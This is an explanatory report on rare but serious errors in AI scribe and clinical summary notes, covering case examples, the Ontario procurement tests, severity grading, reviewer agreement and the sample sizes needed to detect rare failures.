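# Rare, serious errors in AI-written clinical notes and how to detect them

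## What documentation tools do and how their notes go wrong

Clinical documentation tools use a language model, a system trained to predict and produce text, to draft or summarise part of a patient's record. The most familiar is the AI scribe, which records a consultation and turns it into a draft note for the clinician to sign. Other tools summarise a hospital stay for the next doctor or write the instructions a patient takes home. The drafts usually read fluently, but some contain a serious failure, meaning an error that could plausibly change a patient's diagnosis, treatment or safety if nobody corrects it.

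Patients in England have found errors of this kind in their own records. One test result read "null demyelination", meaning it showed no loss of the insulating sheath around the nerves, the damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. An AI scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was wrongly told they had the condition. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 31 August 2026) takes the case from a Guardian report on a warning by the country's statutory patient watchdog. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* adds that the result came from an MRI scan. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name, and another summary left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Stanciuc also describes a note in which a doctor tells a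 patient to keep taking Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

Healthwatch England had published its own findings on 16 July in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). They do not mention demyelination, but they include the story of a patient, a healthcare professional, who spotted a misdiagnosis in a summary, eventually got it corrected and was then told it was a typo. The findings are limited evidence of how often errors occur. According to Healthwatch England's *Full Public Committee Papers* (2026), 44 volunteers answered the survey of experiences, 30 of them had had an appointment where a scribe was used, and "a small number" reported errors in their records. Some local Healthwatch bodies supplied further cases. People with a complaint are more likely to answer such a survey, and it misses errors that no patient noticed.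 Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians who write their own notes, and one respondent found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones.

The cases are of three kinds. A hallucination is a statement in the draft that the source (the transcript or patient record the model writes from) does not support, such as the Prozac advice. An omission is a clinically important fact that is in the source but missing from the draft, such as the repeat prescription. A distortion is a fact from the source that the draft alters, as with the swapped drug and the lost "null". Strictly speaking, the source does not support a distorted statement either. Studies that count only hallucinations and omissions therefore have to fit distortions into one of those categories, which makes their totals hard to compare with those of studies that count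 distortions separately.

### From the consultation to the permanent record

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of documentation tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, divides the path from speech to record into five steps. A microphone captures the conversation. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into a transcript that marks who spoke. A language model drafts a note from the transcript, and some products also give the model the patient's existing record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft. The approved text then enters the record.

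The first errors occur in transcription, when the software omits a word, substitutes another, inserts one that nobody spoke, or attributes a sentence to the wrong person. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) counted such errors in twelve consultations between medical students and people trained to play patients. One physician transcribed each recording by hand, a second checked the transcript, and the researchers compared it with one from NotebookLM, a general-purpose Google product. NotebookLM got 3.3% of the words wrong overall, but 7.2% of the patients' words and 1.9% of the students'. The consultations averaged 2,226 words and contained an average of 19 errors that changed the meaning of a word or phrase. Eight of those 19 involved medical terms, such as atorvastatin, angina and troponin, and prompting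 the model to expect such terms did not help. About a fifth of all word errors occurred when both people spoke at once. The twelve consultations followed a single clinical scenario, and NotebookLM is not a clinical scribe, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial scribes, though the kinds of error probably do.

A low average error rate can hide dangerous errors, because losing "um" and losing "null" each count as one deleted word. O'Kane and colleagues cite an orthodontic dictation in which the instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day came out as a minimum of ten minutes. They also note that speech recognisers often miss the "mm-hm" or "uh-uh" that patients use to answer yes or no.

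Transcription errors are hard to catch later because a draft can match the faulty transcript word for word and still misreport the consultation. In the demyelination case, the speech recogniser may have deleted "null", or the language model may have dropped it while rephrasing. Finding out which happened would require both the recording and the transcript, and some products delete both automatically.

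The speech recogniser should transcribe everything, but the language model has to leave most of it out of the note, which takes judgement about what a later reader needs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI reviewers, with clinicians checking samples, to look for errors in the 565 notes. Two of the three products documented physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where no examination can take place. In one recording, the clinician says that they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot, yet the note has an examination section that describes the rash. The description came from the conversation, but a later doctor who reads it under that heading will take it for something a colleague saw. In another consultation, two products recorded a treatment as given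 although the clinician had explicitly taken it back.

Some of the errors in that study depended on the set-up. The scribes also invented patient identities and dates, but Fox and colleagues point out that they had not given the scribes a patient record, which in many clinics would have filled in those fields beforehand.

The clinician's sign-off is the last check before a note enters the patient's record. Clinicians catch many errors in review, but they tend to miss omissions because they have to notice that something is absent. Fortune (2025) reported a case from England in which a tool that summarises medical documents produced false diagnoses of angina and diabetes, and the practice apparently failed to correct them before they entered the patient's record. Once an error is in the record, later readers take it as fact. Healthwatch tells patients that the scribe's summary goes into the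 record they can view in the NHS App, so the patient may be the next person to check it, and other software may read it too.

### Hospital summaries and discharge instructions

O'Kane and colleagues observe that a single recording can already produce patient letters, referrals and aftercare advice as well as the visit note. Other documentation tasks start from the written record. The table compares the visit note with two of these tasks, and the failures in the last column are illustrative.

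| Task | What the model reads | Who relies on the result | A possible serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note | Transcript of one consultation, sometimes with parts of the record | The treating clinician and later colleagues | A similar-sounding drug replaces the one prescribed |
| Hospital-course summary | Notes, test results and medication lists from the whole stay | The family doctor or the next hospital team | A drug that the ward stopped on day three appears as current |
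| Discharge instructions | The summary, the final medication list and the follow-up plan | The patient or a carer at home | The advice to return if a fever develops is missing |

The readers differ in which errors they can catch. A family doctor who sees two blood thinners on a medication list may suspect a mistake, but a patient at home has little to compare the instructions with.

All three tasks rely on the same capability, summarising, which means selecting facts from a longer text and restating them in fewer words. A weakness in summarising, such as a tendency to drop negations when shortening a sentence, could cause errors in visit notes, hospital summaries and discharge leaflets alike. A fault in speech recognition affects the hospital summary only indirectly. Once a misheard diagnosis is in the record, a model that summarises the record faithfully will repeat it.

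The tasks also differ in length. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Pain" is usually one token, while "atorvastatin" may take several. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. A consultation of the length that Nolan and Burke recorded comes to perhaps 3,000 tokens, which fits easily into any current model's window. The notes from a month in intensive care can be many times longer. If they exceed the window, the software has to cut something before the model starts, and the summary could omit an allergy that a nurse recorded on the day of admission because the model never received it.

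### The Ontario procurement tests

Stanciuc counts 27 AI scribes in use across the health service in England, and an error in one product is weak evidence about the others. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested a large group of products by sending the same two simulated recordings of doctors and patients to every company bidding for a place on its list of approved scribes. The companies returned the notes their products had made, and medical professionals from two provincial health bodies judged the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (12 May 2026) reports what these evaluators wrote about the 20 companies that won approval.

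All 20 products showed at least one kind of inaccuracy. Nine hallucinated. Some notes proposed blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and evaluators also found the statement "no masses found", which had no basis in the recording. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings, and six did so in both.

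These are counts of companies, each tested on two recordings, so "nine of 20" does not mean that 45% of notes in Ontario's clinics contain hallucinations. The tests may also have made the products look better than they are. The companies made the notes offline and signed a statement that nobody had edited them, but the Auditor General of Ontario warned that a company could have processed a recording several times.

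The overlap between products is more informative than any single count. When 12 of 20 products get a drug wrong on the same two recordings, something in those recordings, perhaps an unusual name or an unclear pronunciation, probably made the error likely. Several products may also share a speech recogniser or language model, and the totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy think tank, regards the inaccuracies as a manageable risk if procurement is disciplined and humans review the notes. Ontario's scheme was weak on both counts. Accuracy of the notes made up 4% of the score, compared with 30% for a company's presence in the province. With no minimum for accuracy, a product could score zero on it and still win approval. Doctors had guidelines for reviewing the notes but did not have to confirm in the software that they had done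 so. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum thresholds in future and to examine whether mandatory confirmation is feasible. It rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight.

### Frequency, severity and condition

A rare error can do more harm than a common one. A misspelt street name in every tenth note is a nuisance, but one lost "null" in ten thousand notes can start treatment for a disease the patient does not have. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of UK general practitioners from August 2025, 45 of the 141 doctors who used scribes reported errors often or always, among them 20 who described significant to critical implications. These figures reflect the doctors' impressions and leave out any errors they overlooked. O'Kane and colleagues cite annotations that classed 44% of hallucinated sentences as major, against 16.7% of omissions, although omissions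 were more common. The same review found that average scores for note quality did not reliably track clinical safety.

Three quantities describe any attempt to find such errors. Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes and 10 of them name the wrong drug. The error's base rate, or share of all notes, is 1%. A check that flags 8 of the 10 flawed notes has a sensitivity of 80%. If it also flags 99 of the 990 sound notes, its false-alarm rate is 10%, and a reviewer has to open 107 notes to find 8 errors.

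A base rate is an average over all notes, and the average can conceal a high rate in a few of them. The invented examination is a failure mode, a recurring kind of error with a common cause or condition, and in the notes that Fox and colleagues studied the condition was the telephone. (A similar error appears in AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’*, where Australian doctors describe a neurological examination that never took place.) Imagine a clinic that holds one consultation in fifty by telephone, with a scribe that invents an examination in one telephone note out of five and never in any other. More generally, if *p* is the share of notes written under the condition, *a* the failure rate under it and *b* the failure rate elsewhere, then

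base rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

For the imagined clinic this gives 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.004, or 0.4%. Someone who reads 100 notes at random has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no invented examinations, but can expect to see about 20 if all 100 are telephone notes.

The telephone is an easy condition to suspect, because anyone who knows how the consultation took place can see that the note must be wrong. Other conditions are not apparent from the note. A failure might become common only when the input is very long, or only when it contains a trigger, which is a particular word, token or passage that makes the failure much more likely. The word "null" may be a trigger, since a tool that handles "no evidence of demyelination" correctly might still make errors on the less usual wording. One case cannot establish that, and neither could a random sample of notes unless it happened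 to include enough results phrased the same way.

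## Defining a serious failure and measuring how often it occurs

To count serious failures, a reviewer has to judge whether the draft contains an error and how much harm that error could do. The first judgement can be hard because a note has to shorten and rephrase what people said. Reviewers disagree about both judgements, which is one reason published error rates vary so widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, gives hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

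### Three severity scales

The simplest scale has two grades. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) classifies an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. For example, omitting the word "null" from the demyelination result is a major error, while misspelling a street name is minor.

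This rule puts a blood test taken a week late in the same grade as a fatal overdose. For the major errors, Asgari and colleagues therefore used a second scale, adapted from the safety assessment of medical devices, with five levels of harm from "minor" to "catastrophic". The level depends on the injury, whether the patient would recover and how many patients the error affects. The death of one patient is "major" and the death of several is "catastrophic", so "major" is much narrower here than in the two-grade split. The levels are difficult to apply, as the demyelination case shows. A reviewer who considers only the false diagnosis might choose "significant", which covers significant psychological trauma in a single patient. Another might imagine the patient starting an unnecessary drug with severe side effects and choose a higher level.

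Asgari and colleagues then combined the level of harm with the likelihood of the error, on a scale from "very high" (more than 90%) to "very low" (less than 1%). Each of their experiments had only 25 notes, so a single flawed note produces an error rate of 4%. Twenty-five notes are too few to distinguish an error that affects one note in 200 from one that affects one in 10,000.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a pilot of an AI scribe in the clinics of University of California, Davis Health in July and August 2024. Physicians in the pilot graded errors from 0 to 5. A 0 meant negligible risk to the patient, the physician or the health system, and a 5 meant potential for serious and imminent harm if nobody corrected the error. The physicians used their own judgement for the grades in between.

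The grades are hard to reconcile. A note that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own received a 2. A false statement that the patient was on methadone, an opioid, received a 3, and a false diagnosis of diabetes received a 4. A note that left out a CT scan the clinician had discussed received a 5. The methadone error could change what another doctor prescribes, so it would be major under the two-grade rule, but Taylor and colleagues counted only grades 4 and 5 as serious.

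They also converted the grades into a quality score out of 4. Each of four error types (omission, hallucination, bias, and the accidental inclusion of inaccurate or misattributed material from the visit) contributes 1 minus 0.2 times its severity. A note whose only fault is a grade 5 hallucination scores 3.0, which is better than the 2.8 given to a note with two grade 3 errors of different types. The median note scored 4.0, but a median doesn't show whether a few of the notes were dangerous.

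Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA), a method from engineering, accounts for how likely a clinician is to notice an error, which neither scale records. Analysts list the ways a system can fail and score each one for how often it occurs, how severe its effects are, and how easily someone would detect it before it does harm. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to summaries written by a language model. Their panel of eight experts drew up 14 failure modes and a five-point scale for each of the three scores.

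Detectability matters because equally severe errors can differ greatly in how easy they are to notice. One AI scribe tested by Fox and colleagues recorded a spoken temperature of 37°C as 13.7°C, which most clinicians would question. A wrong but plausible dose or a missing allergy has no such obvious sign of error.

Engineers often rank failure modes by multiplying scores for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. On five-point scales, a lethal error that almost never occurs (severity 5, occurrence 1) then gets the same rank as a trivial one that occurs constantly (severity 1, occurrence 5) if both are equally hard to detect. Anyone looking for rare, serious failures should therefore keep severity as a separate number.

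| Scale | Grades | What the reviewer judges | Who graded the drafts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major/minor split | 2 | Whether the error could change diagnosis or management | Two doctors per note, with a senior clinician settling disagreements | The article gives no coefficient |
| 0 to 5 harm scale | 6 | Potential for harm if nobody corrects the error | The physician who had seen the patient | Not measurable with one rater per note |
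| FMECA | 5 each for occurrence, severity and detectability | Which of 14 failure modes is present, how severe it is and how easy to detect | Several reviewers working independently | Moderate to substantial for the failure mode, good for severity and detectability |

### Getting two reviewers to agree

Percentage agreement flatters reviewers when errors are uncommon. Suppose two reviewers each flag one note in ten at random, without reading any of them. They agree on 82% of the notes, because both pass 81% and both flag 1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share that chance alone would produce, then

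κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The random pair scores 0, and a pair that always agrees scores 1.

Bednarczyk and colleagues had reviewers grade 36 discharge summaries that an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, wrote from real records at Geneva University Hospitals. The reviewers graded in two rounds and agreed more in the second. But all 36 summaries came from only four patients, so the reviewers may have agreed partly because they came to know those four histories. Agreement on new patients could be lower.

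Fox and colleagues sorted errors into three grades. A critical error would plausibly change clinical action or safety, a supporting error degrades the record without changing what happens next, and a peripheral error has no plausible consequence. AI models did the grading, and clinicians regraded three samples without seeing the models' answers. Clinicians and models agreed on 14 of 20 cases in the first sample (weighted kappa 0.63), 16 of 20 in the second and 9 of 12 in the third, and they never differed by more than one grade.

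The models were more severe than the clinicians in some samples and less severe in others. In the first sample, the models tended to be more severe at the top of the scale than the physician was. In the second, the same physician was more severe than the models in all four disagreements. In the third, a different clinician was less severe than the models in all three disagreements. Most of this disagreement is between critical and supporting, the boundary that determines whether an error counts as a serious failure.

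Clinicians may agree even less on whether an error is real. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged errors that an automated checker flagged. Their agreement was 0.24 on a coefficient that, like kappa, corrects for chance.

A scale can also change meaning when it is used in another setting. Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, applied the major/minor split at a general hospital in Kyoto. The two physical therapists classed an error as major if the statement, left unmodified, could cause problems in managing the patient, including rehabilitation planning and handover. A wrong statement about how far someone can walk could count as major without affecting any diagnosis or prescription. They found errors in 9 of 11 summaries and classed 10 of the 19 hallucinations as major. They found only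 one omission, perhaps because they checked each statement in the draft against the record, which is a better way to find unsupported statements than missing ones.

These experiences suggest that reviewers should have the complete source and the complete draft, along with written rules for settling recurring disputes. When Fox and colleagues gave a physician only the relevant part of most notes, the physician declined to judge two of ten items because the missing fact might have been elsewhere in the note. The rules should cover whether a fact in the wrong section counts as an omission, whether a reasonable clinical inference counts as a hallucination, and what to do when the recording is unclear.

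Severity is easier to judge if reviewers ask whether a clinician who believed the draft would do anything different and, if so, what the worst harm is that could plausibly follow for this patient. They should separately score whether the signing clinician would spot the error, because otherwise they will rate dangerous errors as less severe when they look easy to catch. Each severity grade needs a few examples from the clinic's own notes. Reviewers should grade a first batch independently and calculate their agreement before they discuss it. They should then rewrite the rules that led to disagreement and test the new wording on fresh notes from different patients.

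### Rates per sentence and rates per note

Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors annotate 450 notes from 18 experiments. Each experiment used 25 transcripts, nearly all from PriMock57, a public collection of mock consultations between real clinicians and actors. The doctors checked every note sentence for support in the transcript, and every transcript sentence for clinically relevant facts missing from the note. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and classed 84 of them (44%) as major. They found omissions for 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) and classed 286 of them (16.7%) as major.

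The 1.47% hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the 3.45% omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts. Transcripts are about four times as long as notes, so there were nine omitted sentences for every hallucinated one. A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

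A rate per sentence also looks reassuringly small. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so the 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions come to about 0.8 major errors per note. How many notes contained an error is a different matter, because it depends on how the errors clustered. If every one of the 191 hallucinated sentences was in a different note, they affected 42% of the notes. If they were packed together as tightly as possible, they would fit into about seven notes, or less than 2%. If they struck sentences independently of one another, the expected share is

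1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%.

The sentence rate is compatible with all three, so nobody can compare it directly with a rate per note.

The pooled rate also hides large differences between the experiments. In one, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript, then wrote the note from that list. This produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions in 25 notes, compared with 4 and 24 when the model wrote the notes directly using a structured prompt. The best version, which made the model fill in fixed fields and follow detailed style rules, had 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. Asgari and colleagues compared prompts on the same transcripts, so the best result may partly reflect tuning to those consultations. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4. All of them worked for Tortus AI, and the starting prompts came from its product.

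In the Davis pilot, 31 volunteers produced 7,545 drafts with the scribe and rated 356 of them (4.7%). Taylor and colleagues report accidental omissions in 64 of the rated notes (18%), hallucinations in 41 (11.5%), accidental inclusions in 33 (9.3%) and bias in 4 (1.1%). Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error of grade 4 or 5. That figure is sensitive to the cut-off, because the 356 notes had 23 errors at grades 4 and 5 but another 36 at grade 3, the grade of the false methadone entry.

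Taylor and colleagues used "hallucination" in a narrower sense, only for material that nobody had discussed. They classed facts from the visit that the scribe misattributed or got wrong as accidental inclusions. They defined an omission as anything the physician would have included if writing the note alone, which varies from one physician to the next.

The pilot's main strength is that physicians rated notes about real patients they had seen, typically about four hours earlier. They knew the context, but they compared each draft with their memory of the visit, so the count excludes any errors they overlooked. They were also early adopters of the technology. Each was supposed to rate 20 notes, but most rated fewer. Taylor and colleagues describe the grades as subjective and recommend that other institutions calibrate the scale locally.

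### The census of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues attempted a more exhaustive count in August 2026, using 565 notes from 142 consultations. The consultations were the 57 in PriMock57, 45 simulated American clinic visits and 40 scenarios that the team wrote. Thirty of those 40 scenarios included details that scribes tend to mishandle.

Claude Opus 5 first read every note twelve times, looking for one kind of error in each of the first eleven passes and for anything else in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them as high or medium importance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, a model from a different developer, then each checked those 5,898 against the full note and transcript. Both were told to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. A candidate counted as verified if both models accepted it. If they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4,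 decided.

The two reviewers, Claude and GPT-5.5, agreed on 86.2% of candidates. Because Claude accepted only 9.4% of them and GPT-5.5 only 18.7%, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 75%, and kappa was a moderate 0.44. The final set contained 618 candidates from 177 notes, which is 31.3% of all notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

The search passes overlapped, so one error could count several times. The 618 findings correspond to about 265 distinct errors under one grouping and between 352 and 529 under another. The share of notes is unaffected because each note counts once, however many findings it has.

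Many of the findings would be dangerous in a real record. The largest group concerned allergies and medication. One note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The AI graders classed 476 of 617 findings as critical. The 31.3% includes notes with only less serious findings, so the share with at least one critical finding may be lower.

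Clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the AI reviewers had verified. A physician who co-wrote the study upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. Both also checked candidates that the first stage had proposed and the AI reviewers had rejected despite rating them highly important. They judged all 13 of these to be genuine errors and graded 11 as critical.

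This has two possible explanations. The AI reviewers may have discarded many serious errors, in which case 31.3% is too low. Or clinicians may tend to accept whatever error they are asked to check. The two clinicians rejected only one of 46 items, and the samples contained no deliberately made-up errors that could have exposed such a tendency. The samples were also small, so the result of 12 out of 12 is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 76%.

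The result is also limited because none of the consultations involved a real patient. The rate ranged from 43.4% of notes in PriMock57 to 13.5% in ten scenarios written by someone who did not know about the planted details, so the overall rate depends on the mix of consultations. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a patient record might have prevented, lowers the overall rate to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues ran the reviewing models only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

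The study comes from Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI output and stands to profit if they are needed. The team used none of the company's commercial products to make the measurements. It published its prompts and findings but kept the scribes' names and the full notes confidential.

### The effect of the review standard

To find out how much the strictness of the review contributed, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidates from about a fifth of the notes again under a lenient instruction. The strict instruction was to reject paraphrases, documentation conventions, justified inferences and clinically immaterial differences, and to reject when uncertain. The lenient instruction was to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, its settings and the evidence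 stayed the same.

| Review standard | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of verified candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%. Reviewing under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude made almost no difference.

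Neither the lenient nor the strict instruction measures serious failures. The lenient one includes trivial faults, so 96.5% is far too high. The strict one fits the definition poorly, because an error that *could plausibly* harm a patient may be exactly the kind that leaves a reviewer uncertain. Someone reviewing for safety would want to leave out trivial errors they were unsure about but still count a possible overdose.

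The standard affects which kinds of error are counted as well as how many. The strict review upheld 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and measurements, compared with 6.1% of suspected omissions and 4.5% of suspected cases where a plan or possibility was recorded as done or definite. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but judging an omission requires a view of what the note should contain. GPT-5.5, one of the two reviewers, re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions and attributed ten of the rejections to the supposedly missing fact appearing elsewhere in the note. A doctor who checks only the medication section might still miss a fact recorded elsewhere.

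This helps explain why omissions made up 23.1% of the verified findings but between 54% and 86% of the errors in earlier audits by human reviewers. The gap can close when studies are compared by the share of notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in the Davis pilot, but the methods differed so much that the match may be a coincidence.

Scribe vendors have also seen error rates change with the review method. In one case that Fox and colleagues cite, the share of content flagged in the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once the researchers treated reasonable clinical inference as supported. In another, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. A hospital that receives a vendor's error rate therefore also needs the reviewers' instructions to tell whether a lower rate reflects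 a better scribe.

### Whether serious failures are rare

Serious failures in drafts are not rare. At the rate in the Davis pilot, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would receive about one draft a day with a grade 4 or 5 error. The rate in the three-scribe census is probably higher, even after discounting the less serious findings, though its consultations were simulated.

These errors are in drafts, and clinicians correct some of them before signing. The Davis physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, but left 143 of 960 notes unedited. Some of those drafts may have needed no changes. None of the studies measured how many serious failures reached the permanent record.

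The counts also don't establish that AI scribes do worse than people. In one of their 18 experiments, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write the notes. These contained slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's notes. Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison, but they cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

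Each failure mode can be rare even when many notes contain a failure. If a scribe had 60 independent failure modes, each affecting one note in 200, about 26% of its notes would contain at least one failure. Fixing one mode would barely lower that percentage, and a reviewer who read 100 notes would probably see no examples of any given mode.

In one consultation in the three-scribe census, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately retracted it and chose a wrist brace, but the notes recorded the splint as applied. All 11 findings of this kind came from that one consultation, out of 142, and represent about two distinct errors. In one other consultation, one scribe attributed a grandmother's breast cancer to the patient's mother, which could change an assessment of inherited risk.

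A single consultation out of 142 is not enough to estimate how often a scribe records a retracted treatment as given. That rate depends on how often clinicians change their minds aloud, which nobody counted, and how often the scribe then records the treatment anyway. Two of the three products made this mistake in the same consultation, so it could be fairly common when a clinician retracts a treatment but still appear in very few notes overall.

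## How many notes a review must read to find a rare failure

When reviewers find no examples of an error, either the tool seldom makes it or they have not read enough notes to find one. Suppose an AI scribe drops the word "null" from a test result in 1 of every 5,000 notes. At that rate, the 7,545 drafts in the Davis pilot would contain one or two such errors. The physicians rated only 356 drafts, so they probably would not have read one with this error.

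### The chance of seeing at least one case

Let *p* be the share of notes that contain the failure. A note picked at random is free of it with probability 1 − *p*. If the notes are independent of one another, all *n* notes in a review are free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one contains the failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1/5,000 and *n* = 356, the chance of finding at least one such error is about 7%. Reading all 7,545 drafts would raise the chance only to 78%, because a batch that size has a 22% chance of containing no such error.

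For a 95% chance of seeing the failure, (1 − *p*)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For a failure in 1 of 5,000 notes, *n* is 14,978. If a clinician needs ten minutes to check each note against its transcript, the review would take about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Taylor and colleagues report that the Davis physicians, who had no transcript to check, took a median of 38 seconds to enter a rating.

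A reviewer who opens a flawed note must also recognise the error. If reviewers recognise the error in a share *s* of the flawed notes they read, *s* × *p* replaces *p* in the formula. Reviewers who recognise half of them need to read almost 30,000 notes.

| Notes with the failure | Chance that 356 notes include a case | Notes needed for a 95% chance | Notes needed if reviewers recognise half the cases |
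|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 7% | 14,978 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

Reviewers who happen to find a rare failure can overestimate its rate. If they find one dropped "null" in 356 notes, they might estimate the rate at 1 in 356, which is 14 times too high. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 64, so a single case proves that the failure exists but gives only a very rough estimate of how common it is.

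### The rule of three

Suppose instead that the reviewers have read *n* notes and found no cases. They now want to know how common the failure could still be. The usual answer is the rate at which a review of that size would have had only a 5% chance of finding nothing, so again (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. The upper bound is therefore about

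*p* = 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 356 notes, the bound is 0.84%, or about 63 of the 7,545 drafts. The physicians reported other serious errors, so the bound applies only to a particular failure that none of them reported. Even if the dropped "null", at 1 in 5,000, were 42 times as common, a review of this size would still miss it about one time in 20.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.84%, more than 95% of such reviews would include at least one case. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.84%. A hospital that finds this too lenient can choose another level, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* offers a more flexible formula for doing so. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and the bound for 356 notes rises to 1.3%.

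The rule is an approximation, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples larger than 30. For smaller samples, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The best prompt in the experiments by Asgari and colleagues produced no major omissions in 25 notes. By this formula, that result is compatible with a major omission in up to 11% of notes.

Drug safety researchers use the rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* finds it in the medical literature as early as 1975 and describes its use as a regulatory requirement. The rule can also help to plan a study. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, had a target of 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. A hospital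 could plan a review of notes in the same way, by dividing 3 by the failure rate it would not tolerate. If that rate is 1 in 5,000, it needs 15,000 notes.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also warns that a count of zero depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. Reviewers who recognise only half the cases have in effect read half as many notes. This would double the bound for the Davis sample to about 1.7%, or 127 of the 7,545 drafts.

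### Notes from the same doctor

These calculations treat every note as independent, but notes from one doctor tend to resemble each other because the doctor has the same accent, sees similar patients and reads out test results in the same way. If a doctor always says "normal", the scribe can't drop the word "null", and the fiftieth note from that doctor adds little to the first ten.

The design effect measures this loss of information. If each doctor contributes *m* notes, it is

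1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The correlation ρ is 0 if two notes from the same doctor are no more alike than two notes from different doctors, and 1 if each doctor's notes either all contain the failure or all lack it. Dividing the number of notes by the design effect gives the number of independent notes that would provide roughly the same information.

The Davis physicians rated a median of 11 notes each. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. The 356 notes therefore give about as much information as 178 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of 1.7% rather than 0.84%. Reviewers have to guess ρ because they cannot measure it for a failure they have never seen. For a failure that affects only a few doctors, ρ is close to the failure rate in those doctors' notes. A value of 0.1 therefore describes an error that occurs in one note in ten for a few doctors and in no notes for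 the rest.

The loss grows as each doctor contributes more notes. If the same 31 physicians had supplied all 14,978 notes, each would have contributed about 483. With ρ still at 0.1, the design effect would be about 49, and the collection would provide roughly as much information as 300 independent notes. Reviewers would have read 42 times as many notes to get less than twice the information.

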